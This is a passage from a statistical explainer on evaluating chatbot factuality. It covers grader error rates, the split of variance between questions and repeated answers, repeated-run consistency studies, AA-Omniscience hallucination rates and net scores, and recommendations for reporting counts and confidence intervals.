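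The result is also unstable when s and f are close together (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), because the formula then divides by a small number. That paper also covers a method that starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's labels for the other answers. This method avoids the division, so a weak grader harms the estimate less.

Using one correction for every model assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. That may be wrong, because RECOM's shuffled contradiction rates ranged from 16% to 32%. If the classifier caught 80% of contradictions for both models but wrongly flagged 32% of Gemini Pro's non-contradictory answers and only 16% of Llama 3's, the corrected rates would be 23% and 14%. The gap would then shrink from 18 points to 9 instead of growing to 30. Shuffled rates are only a rough guide to f,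 though, because a real neutral answer is at least on the right topic. Someone would have to read and label a sample of Gemini Pro's answers to find out which correction is closer for it.

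## Does the split lie between questions or between repeated answers?

Suppose careful checking confirms that a model gives many supported and many contradicted answers. The model might be reliably right about some questions and reliably wrong about others. Or it might answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. The mean and SD can be identical in these two cases, but a user would need to take different precautions.

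### Two models with the same mean and SD

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions ten times. The reference supports all of the "fixed" model's answers to five questions and contradicts all of its answers to the other five. For the "coin-flip" model, the reference supports five of the ten answers to each question.

| Model | Supported answers to each of questions 1–5 | Supported answers to each of questions 6–10 | Mean | SD |
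|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Coin-flip | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |

Both models have 50 supported and 50 contradicted answers. Every score is 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 4 for each model. The law of total variance divides this variance into two parts:

total variance = variance of the question averages + average variance within a question

This works because a score's difference from the overall mean equals its difference from its question's average plus that average's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences plus twice their product. Within each question, the scores' differences from their average add up to zero, so the products also add up to zero and only the squares remain.

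The fixed model's question averages are 5 and 1, each 2 points from the overall mean of 3. Its between-question variance is therefore 4, and its within-question variance is 0 because its score on a question never changes. The coin-flip model averages 3 on every question, so its between-question variance is 0 and its within-question variance is 4.

A real model's split probably lies partly between questions and partly between repeated answers. Suppose the reference supported 80% of a model's answers to each of five questions and 20% of its answers to each of five others, and contradicted the rest. The question averages would be 4.2 and 1.8. Each is 1.2 points from the overall mean of 3, so the between-question variance is 1.44. The remaining 2.56 of the total variance of 4 is within questions.

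### How many times must a tester ask each question?

A tester has to ask each question at least twice to tell the two models apart. If each model answered 100 questions once, both would have about 50 supported and 50 contradicted answers. On a second run, the fixed model would get the same label on every question, while the coin-flip model's label would change on about half of them.

When all scores are 1 or 5, the within-question variance is 8 times the chance that two answers to the same question get different labels, so it is 8 × 0.5 = 4 for the coin-flip model. If some answers are neutral, the tester can estimate the variance as half the average squared difference between the two scores. With 100 questions asked twice, a change rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the estimate of 4 is uncertain by about 0.8. Two runs of many questions are therefore enough to estimate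 roughly how much of the variance lies within questions.

Learning about a particular question takes more repeats. This table assumes that answers vary independently. The middle column shows how much between-question variance would appear by chance under the coin-flip model, where the true value is 0. The last column gives the lowest long-run support rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, for a question whose answers have all been supported so far.

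| Answers per question | Apparent between-question variance | Lowest plausible support rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 86% |
| 60 | 0.07 | 95% |

The middle column is the within-question variance divided by the number of answers per question, which a tester can estimate and subtract. The last column can't be corrected this way, because a model that is wrong a quarter of the time can still give ten supported answers out of ten.

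Repeating questions also can't replace asking new ones. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers, enough to estimate the coin-flip model's contradiction rate to within about 3 points. For a model like the fixed one, the margin would still be about 10 points, because the other 900 answers only repeat the first 100. A tester who treated all 1,000 answers as independent would report a margin of 3 points for both models.

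The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model usually gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt, but rewording the prompt may still change it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of whether models disclose their identity. The phrasing of the query explained 26–37% of the variance in responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. Those tests weren't about factuality, but they are a good reason to repeat questions in different words as well as in the same ones.

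### What can one answer per question show about Gemini Pro?

Hasan collected one answer to each question from each model, and took Gemini Pro's mix of labels to imply "inconsistent grounding behaviour across questions". The data are equally compatible with that interpretation and with a model that has a 22% chance of a supported answer, a 35% chance of a neutral one and a 43% chance of a contradicted one on every question. In the second case, all of Gemini Pro's variance of 2.42 would come from differences between repeated answers to the same question.

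A second run on the same questions would have distinguished between two extremes, fixed labels and random ones. If Gemini Pro's labels were fixed, all 100 would stay the same. If they were random draws with the same chances on every question, about 36 would match the first run, because 0.22² + 0.35² + 0.43² is about 0.36. Hasan used the same temperature for every model but doesn't report it, so we can't estimate how much the answers would have varied.

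Even one answer per question can reveal differences between groups of questions. Suppose the passages had contradicted 22 of Gemini Pro's 25 answers about COVID-19 and 21 of its 75 answers about the other diseases. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a gap. But we still wouldn't know whether Gemini Pro would get the same COVID-19 questions wrong again.

Hasan claims that questions and topics explain most of the variation in the composite, and bases this on η² (eta squared), the share of the variance that lies between groups, here the four models. η² was 0.046, so differences between the models' averages account for 4.6% of the variance.

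The other 95.4% is the variance that η² leaves unexplained. Some of it may come from difficulty, but it also includes chance variation between answers, the classifier's mistakes, and the effect of questions that suit one model better than another. The synthetic judge scores add further variation.

A small η² doesn't show that some questions are harder than others, or even that the models are much alike. In an invented example, the reference supports 35%, 50%, 50% and 65% of four models' answers and contradicts the rest, and each model's chance of a supported answer is the same on every question. η² is only 0.045, even though no question is harder than any other and the best and worst models differ by 30 percentage points.

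η² can't detect a split either, because it compares only averages. If we calculate it from Hasan's NLI scores alone, which avoids the synthetic scores, it is only about 0.014, despite Gemini Pro's unusual mix of labels.

Hasan could have come closer to measuring difficulty by averaging each question's scores over the four models, because a question hard for all of them would have a low average. Hasan would still have needed to ask Gemini Pro the same questions again to test whether it contradicts itself.

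### Averaging within a long answer

A split can also lie inside single answers. Suppose a model answers each question with ten sentences, and the reference supports five of them and contradicts the other five. Each answer's average score is 3, the same as for ten neutral sentences, and the SD across answers is 0, although half of what the model writes conflicts with the reference. The law of total variance also applies to sentences within answers, and here it puts all of the variance within answers, where averaging each answer's scores removes it.

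In practice the sentences wouldn't balance so exactly. This table compares four models that write ten-sentence answers:

| Pattern | Contradicted sentences | SD across sentences | SD across answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the answers entirely supported, half entirely contradicted | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Each sentence supported or contradicted at random | 50% | 2 | 0.63 |
| Five supported and five contradicted sentences in every answer | 50% | 2 | 0 |
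| Only neutral sentences | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The mean is 3 in every row. With random sentences, the variance of the answer scores is 4/10, or 0.4, so the SD is 0.63. A reader who saw only that SD might think the model is consistently mediocre, but someone who relies on one sentence of an answer faces the same risk as with the model in the first row.

Averaging over repeated runs also hides contradictions. If a tester asked the coin-flip model each question ten times and published one average per question, the table would show ten scores of 3. The contradictions stay visible only if the tester counts the labels before averaging.

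### What have repeated tests of newer chatbots found?

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on false claims circulating online (Full Fact, 2026). It put each question to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing an article on the claim, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that Full Fact had reached them through a developer channel that most people don't use.

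Some chatbots corrected themselves after the article appeared, often citing it. They had new evidence the second time, so we can learn little about chance variation from those changes. One of Grok's changes looks more like chance. It first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the article came out, it corrected that error but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

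The charity's later benchmark is a better test of repeatability. One of its five criteria is consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving "materially the same answer to the same question over time" and when the question is worded differently. The fixed model would score perfectly on consistency even though half of its answers are wrong, because factuality is a separate criterion.

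For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The models answered many of the questions accurately, but they were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

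Other problems came up on particular kinds of question. Several models described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. Someone who knows about these weaknesses can watch for them, which isn't possible with an error that comes and goes at random. If a tester asks a question only once a day, they can't tell whether the answer changed by chance or because a company updated the model or a new web page appeared. They would need to ask several times on the same day to tell the difference.

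Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, covers more questions. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants, and the models attempted them repeatedly.

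The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%) on a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). All five scored 100% on the lenient version of the family score, which credits a model for succeeding at least once in several tries.

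These results don't fit either of the invented models. If a model had the same 3% chance of an error on every attempt and tried each of the four variants twice, it would get all eight answers right in only 78% of families (0.97⁸). With four tries at each variant, the figure would be 61%. The actual average is about 86%, so the errors must cluster in certain families. If nearly all of them fall in the 14% of families that the models failed, about one in five answers in those families was wrong (0.03/0.142).

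The best models handle most of these tasks consistently and are usually right on the rest. A model with an error rate of one in five might occasionally get each of the four variants in a family wrong, or it might get one variant wrong nearly every time and the other three right.

The wrong answers cluster partly around visual perception, to which Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of them. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. Common mistakes include miscounting objects and misjudging their positions.

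The error rates don't carry over to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built families only from seed prompts that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. They also marked answers to small puzzles right or wrong, rather than comparing answers with a reference text about, say, an outbreak. A model could count mugs very consistently and still give different dengue figures from one day to the next.

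### What can a user do about each kind of split?

If a model's errors are concentrated in certain topics, people can avoid relying on it for those topics. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, used news from six regional BBC services and found a performance gap on Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. Someone who follows Hindi news could go directly to Hindi sources instead.

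However, a split between questions may not follow topics. Suppose five of the fixed model's ten questions are about dengue and five are about chikungunya. If it is right about all the dengue questions and wrong about all the chikungunya ones, the health office in Sorrel Bay can use it for dengue only. But if it is right on three dengue questions and two chikungunya ones, the topic averages are 3.4 and 2.6, and the variance between topics is only 0.16 out of a total of 4. The model's errors never change, but someone asking a new question can't predict them any better than the coin-flip model's.

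Asking again helps only with errors that vary. If a chatbot first reports 412 dengue cases and then fewer than 100, the health office knows that at least one answer is wrong and can look up the figure. The fixed model would answer "fewer than 100" every time, and its consistency could make the office more confident in the wrong number. Two contradicted answers can also differ, for example if one gives 90 cases and the other 250, so comparing only their labels can miss variation in the answers themselves.

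Taking the most common of several answers has similar limits. Suppose that the model that is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half always gives the same wrong answer to a question when it is wrong. The majority of five independent answers would be right 94% of the time on the good half and 6% of the time on the bad half. The model would be more predictable on each question, but its overall accuracy would still be 50%, and it would be wrong more often where it was already weak.

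A majority vote would not make the coin-flip model more accurate, since each answer is as likely to be wrong as right. The health office would have to check every answer that matters against another source, whatever the topic.

The kind of split also affects how errors spread when many people use the same model. If 20 clinics ask the fixed model about the same treatment and it is wrong, all 20 get the same wrong answer. With the coin-flip model, about ten would get a right answer, and the clinics might notice the disagreement if they compared answers. But a fixed error is easier for a developer to reproduce and correct.

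## Do current models combine many right answers with many wrong ones?

Some still do, but this is much less true of the best models than it was a year ago. In November 2025, when Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong. On the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and about 12% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gets at most 4% of the questions wrong, because it usually declines to answer when it doesn't know.

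### How the test works

AA-Omniscience tests models on questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the original questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues kept those that were hard for models from several companies. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions. The models also have to answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

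The model is prompted to give just the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. One question is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty is graded "not attempted", even if it goes on to mention the right answer. In one of the grader's examples, the response is that the model doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is right.

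The net score is:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This score runs from −100 to 100 and is the mean score from Hasan's study on a different scale, so right and wrong answers cancel out in the same way. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, as does one that never answers. A model that never answered would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at launch, but even the tested model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions.

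Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer. Either the net score or the hallucination rate is enough to work out the share of wrong answers once the accuracy is known:

- wrong share = accuracy − net score/100
- wrong share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

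### The first results

This table applies these formulas to four models from the launch. "Neither" combines partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

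xAI's Grok 4 had a very clear split profile. It gave about as many right answers as wrong ones, and its net score was almost the same as that of a model that answers no questions.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The net score shows that difference, but it is less helpful for comparing GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Haiku's net score was slightly higher, but GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. Someone with a reliable way to check answers might well prefer GPT-5.

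Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's model led because it hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked high mainly because of their accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Can a model have a high hallucination rate but few wrong answers?

Yes, because the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the 20 wrong answers divided by the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. If an improved version correctly answers 20 of the questions the model declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. It gets more questions right and the same number wrong, but its hallucination rate is higher, at 20/30, or 67%.

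Four later models, all tested on the original version of AA-Omniscience, show how much this matters. The accuracy and net scores come from successive editions of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, and the other columns are calculated from them. Because the published figures are rounded, the shares of wrong answers could be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
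|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

(The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers.)

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but their hallucination rates were 73% and 49%. The rate measures what a model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer, not how often a user will get a wrong one.

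A low rate is not evidence of knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 8%, and its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

By September 2026, two leading models were tied at a net score of 43 on the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues: Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, which all had at least 65% accuracy, so it must have given fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. If the rate was about the same one setting lower, GPT-6 Astra got about 62% right and 19% wrong, compared with 67% and 24% for Fable 5.1. The tied net scores don't show this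 difference, though it is much smaller than the one between GPT-5 and Haiku.

### Where the leading models stand in December 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, which Gemini 2.5 Flash did at launch.

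According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrong, about 360 in all. From the net score alone, a reader would know only that this share was between 0 and 16.5%.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate works out at about 57% (12/21), although rounding means it could be from 51% to 63%. So when the model doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more often than not, despite an instruction to admit when it doesn't know.

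Some of the 360 wrong answers may come from flaws in the test. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. At that rate, 90 questions here would be faulty, and they could account for up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's apparent errors. Leaked questions are less of a concern so far. Part of the new set is public, but the average net score across 86 models was only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

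For the other leading models, the hallucination rate and the top leaderboard scores limit what the shares of right and wrong answers can be. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so every other model on that leaderboard scores 64 or less. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. If it had answered 70% of the questions correctly, only about 1% of its answers would have been wrong, and its net score of about 69 would have put it in first place. Its accuracy must therefore be lower, at most about 66%.

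| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | below 79% | at least 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | at most 76% | at least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | at most 68% | at most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | at most 66% | at most 4% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks the model second on accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. The rates for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are from Artificial Analysis' October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

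Fable 5.2 gets at least 13 more questions right out of every 100 than Gemini 4 Argon does, and at least 8 more wrong. Gemini Pro and Llama 3 differed in the same way in Hasan's study, where one had both more supported answers and more contradicted ones. But Gemini Pro had about two contradicted answers for each supported one, while Fable 5.2 has more than six right answers for each wrong one.

Which of the two does better depends on the formula. Fable 5.2 is ahead on net score. However, Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall Intelligence Index. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 earns about 10 points of a possible 15 this way:

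10 × 0.79 + 5 × 0.43 = 10.05

Argon gets 4.8 points for rarely guessing, so an accuracy of 53% would be enough for it to overtake Fable 5.2 on this part of the index. Its net score would then be about 51, well below Fable 5.2's 67.

### When one answer is both right and wrong

Each answer in AA-Omniscience is a single name, date or number, so it can't be half right and half wrong as a paragraph can. FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard with questions about images, gives longer answers separate verdicts for coverage and no contradiction, and counts an answer as accurate only if it passes both.

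Reporting the two pass rates separately is useful because different models can have the same overall score. Suppose one model passes on coverage 90% of the time and on no-contradiction 55% of the time, while another passes on coverage 55% of the time and on no-contradiction 90% of the time. Both could have an overall accuracy of 50%. The first model usually includes what matters but often adds something false, while the second usually avoids errors but often leaves out something essential.

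When a model writes a long answer, each detail it adds may supply an essential fact or may be wrong. Deciding whether to include a detail is therefore much like deciding whether to answer at all. A model can become more cautious by saying less, without ever declining a question.

### Is the cause a lack of knowledge or a willingness to guess?

A model usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one and answers anyway. Its share of wrong answers is the share of questions it fails to get right multiplied by its hallucination rate. The first number mostly reflects knowledge and the second mostly reflects willingness to answer, but they don't separate the two perfectly because a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

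Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ almost entirely in how willing they are to answer. Their accuracy was 56% and 55%, but per 100 questions, the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers and left 19 more questions without a definite right or wrong answer.

OpenAI reported an even larger difference on SimpleQA in its announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but its net score (right minus wrong) is −51, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

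If both OpenAI models had learned the same facts, the newer one lost about 2 right answers and avoided 49 wrong ones by declining more questions. Only about 1 in 25 of the answers it withheld would have been right. The two models are unlikely to have learned exactly the same facts, but the comparison suggests that many of o4-mini's wrong answers were guesses based on very little information.

One model can decline more questions than another without being less accurate. On the original AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra may have learned more facts, which would make up for any right answers it lost by declining more often.

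Both causes appear in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. This one includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI attributes o3's results to its making more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The hallucination rate here appears to be a share of all questions, unlike the one in AA-Omniscience. If so, the net scores would be fairly close, at 31 for o1 and 26 for o3, although o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

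On the same reading of the figures, o4-mini gave a right or wrong answer to 84% of the questions and o3 to 92%. o4-mini still gave more wrong answers, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain why it did worse. OpenAI attributes the difference to o4-mini's smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world.

AA-Omniscience's launch results also suggest that knowledge and caution are largely separate. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates, so a developer can't assume that a bigger model will be better at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

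Knowledge accounts for most of the improvement among the top models on the original test. GPT-5 failed to get 61% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of those. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 33% and gave wrong answers to about 73% of those. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have answered about 27% of the questions wrong instead of 24%. About 23 points of the 25-point fall in wrong answers between the two models therefore came from getting more questions right, and 2 or 3 came from guessing less.

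Newer training data can't explain much of that gain, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Leaks of the public questions can't explain it either, because those questions made up only a tenth of the test, while accuracy rose by 28 percentage points.

Willingness to answer therefore better explains why two models with similar accuracy can have very different numbers of wrong answers. The strongest models still guess often, but they now give far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did, a drop better explained by knowledge. More caution could reduce the remaining errors. If Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, as Argon does, fewer than 1% of its answers would be wrong instead of 12%. It would probably lose some right answers too, since a model can't always identify which of its guesses are wrong.

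## What should evaluators report instead of a single average?

Evaluators should at least publish how many of each model's answers were supported, neutral and contradicted. Readers can use these counts to calculate the mean and standard deviation, see how many contradictions the mean hides, and rescore the results with different values for the labels. Evaluators can still report the mean alongside the counts.

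The table below is a fuller report on Gemini Pro and Mistral-7B, filled in as far as Hasan's paper allows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published figures. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

| Item | Gemini Pro | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded answers | 100 | 100 |
| Supported | 22 (15% to 31%) | 1 (0.2% to 5.4%) |
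| Neutral | 35 (26% to 45%) | 74 (65% to 82%) |
| Contradicted | 43 (34% to 53%) | 25 (18% to 34%) |
| Mean score (contradicted = 1, neutral = 3, supported = 5) | 2.58 (2.27 to 2.89) | 2.52 (2.34 to 2.70) |
| SD across answers | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| Grader's error rates | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labels by disease | Not reported | Not reported |
| Label for each question | On request | On request |

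### What is each item for?

Evaluators should report counts alongside percentages because the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of answers. One supported answer in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%. For 30 in 3,000, which is also 1%, the range is 0.7% to 1.4%.

Evaluators should also report which answers they left out. Krishnappa and colleagues dropped every question that any of their five models refused to answer, which left 11,528 of 15,000. That did little harm in a study of opinions, but in a factuality test the same filter would remove the questions that a cautious model declined to answer and a reckless one guessed at.

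Evaluators should state the values behind the mean, because 2.58 is meaningless without them. The standard deviation (SD) adds no information to the three counts, but it lets readers check the arithmetic. It is more useful when answers can have many scores, or when a publisher would otherwise print only the mean. Evaluators should label it "across answers" so that readers don't mistake it for the SD over repeated runs.

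Readers also need to know how often the grader misses contradictions and how often it reports false ones. Measuring this requires a hand-labelled sample and a shuffled baseline. Errors in the answer key matter too, especially in tests of how well a model predicts its own failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service test where such errors could make an agent that was confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent.

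Results by topic can show users where a model is weak, but they are imprecise when each topic has few questions. Hasan had 25 questions on each disease. If the reference contradicted 11 of a model's 25 answers about dengue, the true contradiction rate could be from 27% to 63%. By the sample-size formula that Rudd and colleagues recommend, each topic would need about 377 questions to estimate a rate near 43% to within 5 points.

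The label for every question is the most useful item to report after the counts. It lets other people compare two models question by question, correct a bad reference answer or group the topics differently. For example, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The chemistry questions were especially hard, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models.

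Most of these uses of the data don't require the text of the questions. A table with a question number, a topic and the label for each model's answer would be enough for a paired comparison. The evaluator could then keep the questions private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

### How different are Gemini Pro and Mistral-7B?

Their means are too close to tell apart, but their rates clearly differ.

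| Measure | Gemini Pro minus Mistral-7B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.29 to 0.41 |
| Contradiction rate | 18 points | 6.6 points | 5 to 31 points |
| Entailment rate | 21 points | 4.3 points | 13 to 29 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when the questions are a random sample. For a mean, it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of answers, which gives 0.157 for Gemini Pro and 0.090 for Mistral-7B. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

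√(0.157² + 0.090²) = 0.18

For a rate p, the SD of single answers is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard error of the gap in contradictions is:

√(0.43 × 0.57/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.066

The intervals in the table extend 1.96 standard errors either way. Someone who saw only the means would conclude that the models are about equally good and miss the large differences in behavior that are visible in the rates.

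Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this method to language-model evaluators when most published scores had no error bars. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many tests are too small for the method. They simulated models with known accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

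That is a modest error, but the method fails badly for rates near zero. For Mistral-7B's single supported answer, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, which had no supported answers, it gives 0% to 0%, although 100 questions can't establish that the true rate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 0 in 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The intervals for the label rates in the first table are Wilson intervals.

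To estimate the difference between two models, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, then updates on the counts. Here it estimates that Gemini Pro's contradiction rate is about 5 to 30 percentage points higher than the other model's, with a probability above 99% that its true rate is higher. With 100 answers per model and rates this far from zero, the two methods nearly agree.

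A bigger worry is that Hasan's questions aren't independent. They come in four groups of 25, each about one disease, and a single error about an outbreak may lead a model to get several related questions wrong. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for this by including the correlations between questions in the same group. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

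For groups of 25, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + 24r, where r is the correlation between two answers in the same group. Even a correlation of 0.05 would multiply the standard errors by about 1.5. The interval for the gap in contradictions would then run from about −1 to 37 points, just including zero. The interval for the gap in supported answers would run from about 9 to 33 points, so that gap is more secure. Estimating the real correlation requires the label for each question, and even with the labels, four groups are too few to estimate it well.

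How much of this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. The intervals above are for generalized accuracy. If Hasan wanted to describe only these 100 questions, the choice of questions would add no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty would come from how much each model's answers vary when someone asks the same questions again.

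### Would a paired comparison be better?

Both models answered the same 100 questions, and the calculation above ignores that. A paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and then works out the standard error from the 100 differences. If a question is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out. As a result, the more the two models' scores rise and fall together, the smaller the standard error:

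variance of the difference = variance A + variance B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Hasan published only totals, so we don't know which questions the two models got wrong and can't calculate the covariance. But the totals set limits on it.

The standard error of the 18-point gap in contradicted answers depends on how many questions the two models were both contradicted on. If the 43 questions on which Gemini Pro was contradicted included all 25 on which Mistral-7B was, the models would differ on 18 questions, and the standard error would be 3.8 points. If there were no overlap, they would differ on 68 questions, and the standard error would be 8.0 points, which is still less than half the gap. If the questions are independent, a paired test would therefore find a significant difference whatever the overlap.

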